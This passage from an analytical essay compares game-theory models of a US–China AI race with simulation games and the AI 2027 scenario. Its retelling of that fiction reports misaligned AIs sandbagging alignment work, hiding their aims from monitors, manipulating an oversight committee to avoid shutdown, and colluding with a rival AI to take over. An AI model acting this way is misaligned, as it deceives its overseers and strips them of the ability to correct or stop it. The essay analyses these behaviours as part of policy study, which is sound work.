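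These are their numbers for a trust dilemma, written as the payoff to one state. (In the paper's own table the two mixed outcomes fit the argument only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player in the columns.)

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Changing a single number turns it into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
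|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 1 |

In both games, a state that expects its rival to race should race too. The games differ in the left-hand column, in what a state gains by racing alone. A state that believes its rival's promise to hold back does better by racing if racing alone is worth 12, but by holding back if it is worth 2. With the trust dilemma numbers, holding back makes sense as long as the state thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 9, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival was holding back.

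Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race alone would be worth little, even if superintelligence would bring a military advantage decisive enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, as the case for racing assumes. If that assumption is true, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Hiding the project would be difficult, and a rival whose spies got in could keep pace by stealing the results. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

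The other two dangers arise even if nobody attacks. An AI that can overpower every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to gain that advantage before others caught up, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the makers did keep control, a handful of people in a company or a government would hold the same decisive advantage over their own country, which could undermine the liberal democracy the race was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that anyone who accepts the reason for racing has to accept that the danger is greater.

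Their own example shows how a state could still choose to go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about its survival would go ahead, since 10 is less than 20. If an agreement reduced the chance of China developing it to below 10 per cent, the same government would stop. Like the company in the invented meeting, a government can take the danger of its own system seriously and deploy it anyway because it estimates that the alternative is worse.

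*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the opposite picture. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk, and exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying, the countries are likely to accelerate, and they can get stuck there even though both would gain by slowing down together. When the perceived risks are higher, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The report disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than the titles suggest, because both accounts depend on how bad the players think an uncontrolled AI would be, and a change in that belief can turn one game into the other.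 Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share the same information and perceive the same benefits and risks, and Katzke and Futerman assume rational, well-informed states. These assumptions matter because a trust dilemma requires both governments to fear losing control and each to know that the other does. If one side's officials think the danger is a tenth of what the other side's scientists say, they face a prisoner's dilemma while their rival faces a trust dilemma, and an agreement between them would be much less stable than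 it looked.

### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a model in which both games appear, along with two other outcomes. Each of two states either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, can be much larger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the worst payoff is 0, for a disaster, and a rival's victory can be just as bad.

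| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because the catastrophe would be too costly to risk. |

Suppose the rivals are level, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. By their formulas, both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above that each will pause even if the other doesn't. If losing safely is worth 0.3 of a safe win instead of nothing, the Trust world begins at about 0.8, so making defeat less bad widens the range in which agreement is possible.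 Greater uncertainty about who would win also widens it.

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause than the laggard. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes this frustrated laggard, but derives the result differently.

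Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. This is a fair reading of their model, but the result depends on numbers nobody can measure. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers and others, whose estimates vary enormously, and C is a judgement about how to compare extinction with losing a contest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the algebra, but an advocate and a sceptic would disagree about the typical value of C.

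### What people do in a simulated race

Role-playing games are a useful check on formal models of a race, because people can behave quite differently from the players in those models. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act out a race to advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed the game from an unstructured exercise that began in 2017. Players form four teams, two playing states and two playing multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team has two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort across a predefined tree of AI technologies. The facilitators resolve all the moves together and track each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

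Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe races as destabilising. Players struggled to keep their international agreements robust and to align corporate and national interests. Cybersecurity played a critical part, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier version of the paper, which reported that runners-up regularly went into direct military conflict. Without an agreement about what a state could expect once a rival had powerful AI, a state that was behind could see the rival's deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking first.

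That result supports the models' claim that a team falling behind is dangerous, and it adds an option that most of the models leave out. A losing team in *Racing to the Precipice* can only cut its own safety, but in the games it can also attack the leader. The leader therefore has to worry about being bombed or hacked as well as overtaken, and might deploy a model early, despite doubts about it, to defend itself.

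The games are weak evidence about real governments. The findings come from a structured elicitation of three senior facilitators' experience. The designers made *Intelligence Rising* mainly to teach people about AI risk, and they built a race into the set-up, so the games can't show how often one would start. Players know that nobody will die, which probably makes them quicker to gamble. Testing the formula s = Δ/e would require many games that fixed the lead at different sizes and recorded how much safety the leading team gave up.

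### What the models leave out

The equations treat safety as a single quantity, but real precautions slow a company down by different amounts. A company could keep running a model it doubts but take away its access to the next training run, have a weaker trusted model check its code, or use it only for work that people can easily verify. Some of these precautions barely slow development, and some safety work makes a product more useful. Roussel and colleagues accept that including a third choice, continuing with more safety, would be more realistic than a choice between racing and pausing, but they expect it would be rational only under very specific conditions. The people meeting in the invented case might find such a compromise, or they might pick one because it sounds responsible, even though it does little about their doubts.

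Rivals also misjudge the gap between them. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and enmity is at its highest, but an intelligence agency reports a lead of 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the agency instead overstates the lead, the leader loses the race.

Most of the models also treat a state or a team as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues leave out the tactics of individual companies and assume that governments guide them. Roussel and colleagues name elections as one complication, since a ruling party may prefer a short-term win to a policy that serves the country over decades. In a meeting between a chief executive, a safety lead and two officials, each person may have a different value of e, and the one who most fears the rival may have the most influence.

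The AI itself is the hardest thing to fit into these models. They all treat a disaster as a matter of chance, like a reactor failure, with a probability set by the developer's precautions. If a misaligned AI hid its aims during tests, the developer's estimate of s would be most wrong when the danger was greatest. *Racing to the Precipice* also places the disaster at the end of the race, when the winning team builds its AI, but a developer that uses an untrusted model for its own research is exposed long before that.

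The AI could also influence the race. In the invented case, the model the company distrusts does most of the research programming, so it produces much of the company's lead. Switching it off would make the company safer but slower, and the people deciding might be relying on the model's analysis of how far behind the rival is. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have a strong reason to understate that gap.

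## What does the US–China race do in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes most of the features that the formal models leave out. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, depends on an AI that may be hiding its aims. The AI does nearly all the research that keeps OpenBrain ahead of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company close behind it, and government officials share the decision about whether to switch the AI off. The story splits in October 2027. In one ending OpenBrain keeps using the AI, and AI systems kill humanity in 2030. In the other OpenBrain stops using it, and a small group of people stays in control. The rivalry between the two countries drives events up to the split and continues after it in both endings.

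### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who also wrote one of the seven stories that Clarke and Martin compared. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025.

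*AI 2027* went through many drafts, each of which projected events from the present, one period at a time, until it reached an ending. Each earlier draft was scrapped and the process started again. The scenario also draws on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold. As evidence about real governments, these exercises have the same weaknesses as *Intelligence Rising*.

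The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, and it seemed the most plausible to them. They then went back to October 2027 and looked for the likeliest way humans could stay in control from there. Their notes acknowledge that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point. The race ending is therefore their view of what would probably happen, while the other ending describes what would have to happen for things to go well.

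AI 2027 aims for "predictive accuracy", and neither ending is a recommendation. The notes cite the past forecasting records of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and explain that the dates are roughly the single most likely ones, while the authors' median estimates for artificial general intelligence were somewhat later. The forecast is much less certain after the end of 2026, and the whole argument about racing concerns that later period. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the authors think that year's progress could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than they describe.

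### How the gap shrinks to two months

OpenBrain plans to build AIs that speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues track this with a progress multiplier, which compares how fast a company improves its algorithms with and without AI help. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week's work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier excludes gains from more computing power, which account for about half of AI progress.

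| Date | OpenBrain | China | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Agent-1, multiplier 1.5 | DeepCent is about six months behind; the state starts to merge AI research | The Defense Department buys services |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2, multiplier 3 | Spies steal Agent-2 | Military and intelligence staff join the security team |
| Spring 2027 | Agent-3, multiplier 4 | One spy remains | The contract requires security clearances |
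| August 2027 | Multiplier 25 | Multiplier 10; two months behind | Officials plan to pool companies' computing power |
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4, multiplier 50 | Two months behind | Officials join a committee that manages the project |

China enters the race late because its General Secretary dislikes software companies and would rather build up manufacturing. American chip export controls leave the country with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026, hawks in the party persuade the General Secretary to commit to the race. Chinese companies start by sharing ideas, and within a year their best researchers join a single collective under DeepCent. The state builds a Centralized Development Zone for the collective at a nuclear power plant and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips there. This puts China's project high on the ladder of state involvement while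 the American government is still mostly a customer.

Centralising its AI research doesn't close China's gap with OpenBrain, because China's weaker models slow that research. The Chinese leadership therefore wants OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Its spies expect to get only one chance, so the leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 at once and waiting for a better model. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

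The theft makes each government more hostile and more involved. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage because the Chinese zone has cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent gets the stolen model running and uses it to speed up its research.

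Racing helped make the theft possible. According to the notes, OpenBrain's security staff are capable, but the company mostly blocks them from adopting measures that would slow research. Hurrying to stay ahead of its rivals leaves OpenBrain's model easier to steal, and the theft then gives the company a closer rival and a new reason to hurry. The two-month lead is therefore partly a product of earlier racing.

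By August 2027, DeepCent controls about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. American companies together hold roughly 70 per cent, including OpenBrain's share of about 20 per cent. DeepCent is two months behind and no longer catching up. China has lost its last spy, export controls have tightened, and its AIs speed up research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for America's. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gap to widen.

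When Agent-4 arrives, OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so two months would bring more than eight years' worth (50 times one-sixth of a year). A defence official could see the two-month gap as a crushing advantage that the country would be foolish to give up, while a safety researcher would see only about eight weeks in which to check 300,000 copies of an AI that thinks some 50 times faster than a person.

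### Contracts, clearances and contingency plans

The US government becomes more involved with OpenBrain without deciding to take it over. In late 2026 the Defense Department contracts the company for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027 a staff memo gives the President options up to full nationalisation. His advisers, who are leaders of the technology industry, warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the contract.

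Secrecy limits how many people know what is happening. In January 2027, about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 officials, and several spies have access to Agent-2's full capabilities. Only 10 of the 200 staff work on alignment. In May, the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. The process sidelines or removes some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, because the company or the government fears they would leak. The clearances are meant to stop Chinese espionage, but they also remove some of the staff most likely to argue for caution, and one spy still gets through.

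Outsiders who might have checked the models see little of them. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only external deployment. OpenBrain uses its best model internally, so the British government learns nothing about it.

By August the White House believes that it must keep building more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". It tightens export controls again and catches the last spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing American companies, and ask the Pentagon to prepare a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres.

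A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and rivalry shapes their thinking too. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that such an AI would escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but most of the government would rather extend the American lead. China wants a treaty because it is losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

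### The decision of October 2027

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could reward honesty only where people could check the answers, so it ends up with different goals from the ones OpenBrain wrote down for it. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The people in the story have to work all this out from three pieces of evidence.

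The safety team's first clue comes from adding random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a model worse, but Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging them. Second, probes that look for patterns in the model's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover while doing unrelated work. Third, the team has deliberately built misaligned test models, and OpenBrain's methods could neither reliably remove the misalignment nor reveal it.

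None of this evidence proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes are prone to false alarms, and the test models show only what would happen if Agent-4 were misaligned. Some staff also argue that a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while older models monitor it in a secure data centre. However, Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and runs the company's cybersecurity, which weakens this argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch such an AI in reality, so the committee in the story may have more warning than a real one would.

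The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. Company leaders are interested but don't act. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and leaders in Europe, India, Israel, Russia and China call for a pause.

The White House responds by taking more control because it is worried about misalignment, job losses, and how much power a private company holds. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee, on which company leaders and several officials manage the project together. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest.

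Researchers who distrust Agent-4 tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on this one model, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

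The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other. Two members switching sides would reverse the result. The public anger, the evidence and the Chinese threat are the same in both endings, so the story gives no difference in circumstances to explain the different votes.

### The race ending

After voting to continue, the committee approves some quick fixes, which make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and works on Agent-5. Making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 is much like making it loyal to people, so most alignment research also serves Agent-4's own purpose, and Agent-4 can do much of this work in plain sight.

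OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics and makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop it. It also offers things the committee already wants, including help with military research, untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race. The committee, which was reluctant to stop Agent-4 because it feared China, is now willing to give Agent-5 more freedom because it hopes to beat China.

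DeepCent is by then three months behind. Chinese safety researchers have convinced the General Secretary that misalignment is a danger, and he also understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public supports talks, but OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

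In October, the committee could argue that a pause would let China overtake OpenBrain. China is now offering to pause as well, so the remaining reason to continue is the wish to win. In the terms of the game-theory models, the Chinese government has come to fear losing control and the US government has not, so the US, which is ahead, sees a pause as giving up a victory.

By the end of 2027 senior officials depend on Agent-5 and trust its advice. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could regain control. During 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs tell their leaders the same about the United States. Both countries waive normal rules in special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories. Military commanders set aside their unease about taking people out of decisions.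 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, has recognised what Agent-5 is doing, and the two misaligned systems have agreed to support each other against the humans.

In 2029 the two governments reach a peace agreement that their AIs proposed. Both agree to replace their AIs with a new system, Consensus-1, meant to serve both countries. Consensus-1 instead carries out a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It allows a period of great prosperity, and most people conclude that the alignment problem is solved. In mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons.

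The rivalry therefore helps the takeover before Consensus-1 appears by giving the committee a reason to keep an untrusted model, the President a reason to refuse a pause, and both armies a reason to hand over weapons and factories. AI 2027 adds in its notes that a misaligned AI might be more willing to risk getting caught if it expected the race to make its developers respond with hasty, ineffective alignment work.

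The AIs gain their power through the arms race, then use a peace treaty between the US and China to combine it and avoid fighting each other. Officials had worried in August that a rogue American AI might ally with a foreign government, but the American AI instead allies with China's AI.

### The slowdown ending

When the vote goes the other way, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which makes its alignment team about five times larger. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict one another when pressed on the details. This convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4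 down.

The team then builds Safer-1. It reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training that reasoning to look good, so people can read it and mostly trust it. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because much of its training is the same as Agent-4's, but it can't plot much without somebody noticing. The safer design speeds up AI research less than Agent-4 did. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of research by 20, while Agent-4 had by then reached 70.

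OpenBrain loses its lead, as the opponents of a slowdown predicted. In December 2027 its best usable AI is about as capable as DeepCent's. But the President has already negotiated with the heads of the other American AI companies, who agree to a form of soft nationalization in return for a place in the project. He uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five leading American companies that trail OpenBrain and to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10. The remaining American computing power is in scattered clusters or is needed elsewhere.

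The merger works because the company leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and bringing no lawsuits. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in the notes that it would otherwise be "a huge political and legal nightmare". The enlarged Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some of the people around it begin to fantasise about taking over the world, but fear of betrayal and the new monitoring of AI models keep them from trying.

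#### The failed talks

China sees that a fivefold advantage in computing power will eventually produce a lead it can't close. It wants both sides to slow down and considers war if the Americans refuse. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project, and an international regulator. An appendix goes through the ways in which each country could check on the other:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
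|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, satellites and hackers look for large training runs | A hidden, well-guarded run might escape notice |
| Switching off chips | Inspectors confirm that AI chips aren't running | Very costly, and each side would assume the other had hidden some |
| Monitoring devices on chips | Tamper-resistant hardware reports what each chip is doing | Each side has to let the other help to design and install it |
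| AI lie detectors | Officials answer questions about compliance | Politicians don't want lie detectors to spread |

An agreement could survive small violations. A country that hid 5 per cent of its previous computing power could do research at only about 5 per cent of its former speed, although over time cheating would favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. Engineers on both sides expect the chip devices to work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to appear to give in. The talks produce no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls and adds location tracking and other controls to chips.

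#### Racing with a safer model

By January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the slowdown has set its usable capability back by about three months. OpenBrain found a better training method by trying many ideas and reading each model's reasoning to see which goals had taken hold. AI 2027 lists one possible technique as spending about 40 per cent of computing power on alignment training instead of 1 per cent, which few developers would do if a rival were about as advanced.

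DeepCent can't make that trade. Its researchers know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. But China would fall further behind if it slowed down, so its leaders look for a quick method that doesn't reduce performance much. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. The leaders give in to wishful thinking and order DeepCent to adopt a method that everyone present thinks will probably work, but it fails. The American vote for caution has given OpenBrain time to fix its AI but hasn't given China any more time.

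The United States also comes under pressure again. In February OpenBrain is back in the lead, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40 per cent. Safer-3, which gives excellent advice, presents the President with three strategies: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race hard at the risk of war, or make a deal that achieves most of what each side wants. He chooses to race and hopes that China won't fight. Both countries set up zones for robot factories, as they do in the race ending.

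In April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human in every field. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the alignment team knows that it would discover any mistake too late. Some members ask for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is so close behind, and the AIs go on to design their successors. Opponents of a slowdown used the same reasoning the previous October, but this time the model happens to be aligned.

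Safer-4 suspects that China's new model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts, who suspect a trick and won't share the model's weights, so the people best placed to expose DeepCent-2 can't examine it directly. The Chinese do agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 is in fact misaligned but passes them, perhaps because it is effectively in charge of security at the data centres where the tests run.

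DeepCent-2, which has no loyalty to China, then secretly tells Safer-4 that it will betray the country in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs present their governments with a public peace treaty. Consensus-1 again enforces it, running on new chips that can run nothing else. The two countries replace their chips in step, so that if one of them broke the agreement when 30 per cent of its chips had been replaced, it would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything its rival had. Of the two governments, only the American one knows about the secret deal. Around 2030 protests break out in China, its AIs sabotage the attempt to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections and a world government under American control.

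### What the branch changes and what it leaves alone

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Agent-4 | Designs Agent-5 to serve itself | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Human alignment experts | About ten in the secret group | Several dozen more, then hundreds |
| OpenBrain's computing power | No merger | Rises from 20 to 50 per cent of the world total |
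| Late 2027 diplomacy | President rejects China's offer of a pause | Talks fail |
| China's AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Robot and weapons build-up in 2028 | Both countries, under AI direction | Both countries, under AI direction |
| Treaty | AIs arrange Consensus-1 in 2029 | AIs arrange Consensus-1 in 2028 |
| Who ends up in control | Misaligned AIs | A committee of American executives and officials |

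The United States and China race in both endings of AI 2027, although the endings' names may suggest that only one contains a race. The endings differ in whether OpenBrain stops using one untrusted model while it races, and in the measures that follow from that decision. Comparing them therefore shows what a period of caution might achieve under rivalry, but not how much less likely a takeover would be without rivalry.

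The comparison is muddled even as a test of caution, because the slowdown also brings in outside experts, a merger of American companies and a more transparent kind of model, and a reader can't tell which of these prevented a takeover. The slowdown ending also depends on alignment being solvable in about three months once researchers can read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their technical assumptions in this ending as optimistic. If those assumptions were wrong, the committee could vote to slow down and still lose control to Safer-4 in the spring.

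Details from before the story's split offer some support for treating the race as a cause of the fatal vote. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release AIs that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are roughly six months behind, and OpenBrain would still lead them after a three-month setback. DeepCent is the only rival close enough to catch up, and it is the one that opponents of a slowdown mention. Without DeepCent, they would have had to argue from the ambiguity of the evidence alone.

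Those who wanted to continue might still have won without DeepCent close behind. The executives and officials on the committee would give up much of their own power by slowing down, and the chief executive wants to continue. OpenBrain had also been ignoring warnings from its alignment staff since the spring, and generally expected anyone who objected to prove the danger. Finding out how much DeepCent contributed would require a third ending, with the same October evidence but with DeepCent a year behind. An ending in which the President accepted China's offer in November would be nearly as informative. *AI 2027* says that many other branches were explored during writing, and it invites readers to write their own, with prizes for the best.

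Agent-4 also has the same misaligned goals before both votes, and the race ending is fatal only because of those goals. AI 2027 suggests in its notes that most leading AI companies are arguably aiming for something like the race ending, and expect it to go well because they think their AIs won't be misaligned. If Agent-4 had been aligned, the committee's vote to continue might have looked like good judgement.

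The slowdown ending is also worse than its place in the table suggests. A misaligned AI still takes effective control of China, helps overthrow its government, and receives a share of space. People in the United States avoid this, but the Oversight Committee holds power it was not elected to hold. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee might hand that power to Congress and eventually to the public, or might use it to end democracy permanently. Under the definition of takeover used here, the ending is a failure of control in China and a concentration of human power in the United States. A single yes-or-no entry for takeover would not show either outcome.

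### Disputes over the politics, and later revisions

The least convincing political step may be the President's choice in February 2028. By then his government has proof that an American AI deceived its makers, an adviser that recommends weighing a deal, and a rival making vague threats of nuclear war. It has also just seen how quickly a lead can disappear. He chooses to race anyway, and the explanation amounts to a hope that China will back down. Leaders do make such choices, but the ending depends on the gamble succeeding. AI 2027 defends the choice as a prediction of behaviour, not an endorsement.

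Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma requires both governments to fear losing control. In *AI 2027*, China fears this by November 2027, but the United States never quite does. The scenario's bad ending is therefore consistent with their theory if an American president who had read the leaked memo would still see the contest mainly as something to win. Readers who find this implausible are disputing the scenario's assumptions about the president's psychology more than its account of AI.

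The months after the slowdown vote fit the Subversion world in the formal model of Roussel and colleagues, since OpenBrain pauses and DeepCent rushes ahead. Yet China, the laggard, also asks for a treaty in both endings. Both behaviors make sense if a losing country wants both sides to stop but won't stop alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the leader, the United States, the obstacle to an agreement, whereas many in American debate assume that China would refuse or cheat.

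Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the US–China race is to a significant extent a fiction, and his objection could apply to China's entry into the race in AI 2027. The scenario depends on the General Secretary changing his mind in mid-2026. If he had stayed sceptical, China would have had no central project and much less reason to steal Agent-2, and OpenBrain could have paused with little fear of DeepCent.

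The scenario also contains less fighting than Katzke and Futerman's argument or the *Intelligence Rising* games suggest. Both governments plan for war, but neither starts one. They build up forces around Taiwan, exchange cyberattacks and then make peace on terms their AIs propose. If China struck first, there might be no AI takeover, or a wartime rush to deploy AI might lead to one. The scenario doesn't show which is more likely.

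Later changes to *AI 2027* concern timing. A July 2025 update pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder, an AI better and faster than the best human programmers, by a year and a half, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. A November 2025 note explains that 2027 was the most likely year at publication, not the median. A December 2025 update replaced a graph of AI progress because its original curve had been generated incorrectly, and stated that Lifland's overall median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the scenario came out.

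Later dates would change the politics as well as the technology. In the scenario, the committee votes about seven months after OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder, with the 2028 presidential election still ahead. If that coder arrived in 2030, another president would face the decision. The two-month American lead would also change, perhaps by a lot, because it depends on a theft in February 2027 and on how many chips each country has that year. A 2026 scenario from the same group also has several American companies close together instead of one far ahead of the rest.

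## What role does rivalry play in other recent scenarios?

In AI 2027, rivalry pushes people to keep using a model they have doubts about, stops them from pausing, and gives misaligned AIs something to exploit. We can look for the same three roles in other scenarios from 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of them include rivals, although the rival that matters is sometimes another American company. The scenario with the fiercest contest between governments doesn't end in an AI takeover.

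### Who is competing, and how closely

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from two changes to AI 2027. Three American companies compete closely, with NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs each a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 no longer accepts being shut down. China's DeepCent begins more than six months behind and closes the gap by stealing OpenBrain's models. The scenario keeps the original dates so that other changes stand out, but it also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. The closer race alone therefore can't explain the different outcome.

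*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Amadori and colleagues, focuses more on states than companies. They assume that countries fail to coordinate on preventing dangerous AI, and ask what superpowers and weaker "middle powers" would then do. They expect the superpowers to run a heavily state-sponsored race to superintelligence that ends in one of three ways: one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, people lose control of the AI and are killed or permanently disempowered, or a state that is falling behind attacks and starts a major war. They don't estimate the leader's advantage in months, but argue that it can only grow once AI does most AI research, because the best AI then also produces the fastest improvements.

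*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI that automates its own research improves rapidly or progress levels off, and in whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. In Plateau and Big AI, the systems stay too limited to take over, whatever governments do. The other three are Diplomacy, in which an accident prompts negotiations; Arms race, in which both superpowers run secret state projects; and Take-off, in which AI companies automate their own research with government backing.

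Rivalry between states appears in the longer list of factors behind those two variables, though it isn't one of the two. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which could be true or false. Two concern the United States and China directly. The American lead counts as narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Rivalry counts as escalating if both governments have launched big projects to reach a decisive advantage first, for example by investing more than 10 billion dollars or nationalising companies. These definitions are unusually precise, but a one-month lead and an eleven-month lead both count as narrow. In the formal models, that difference could decide whether a developer has time for a safety investigation.

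### Using a model that may be misaligned

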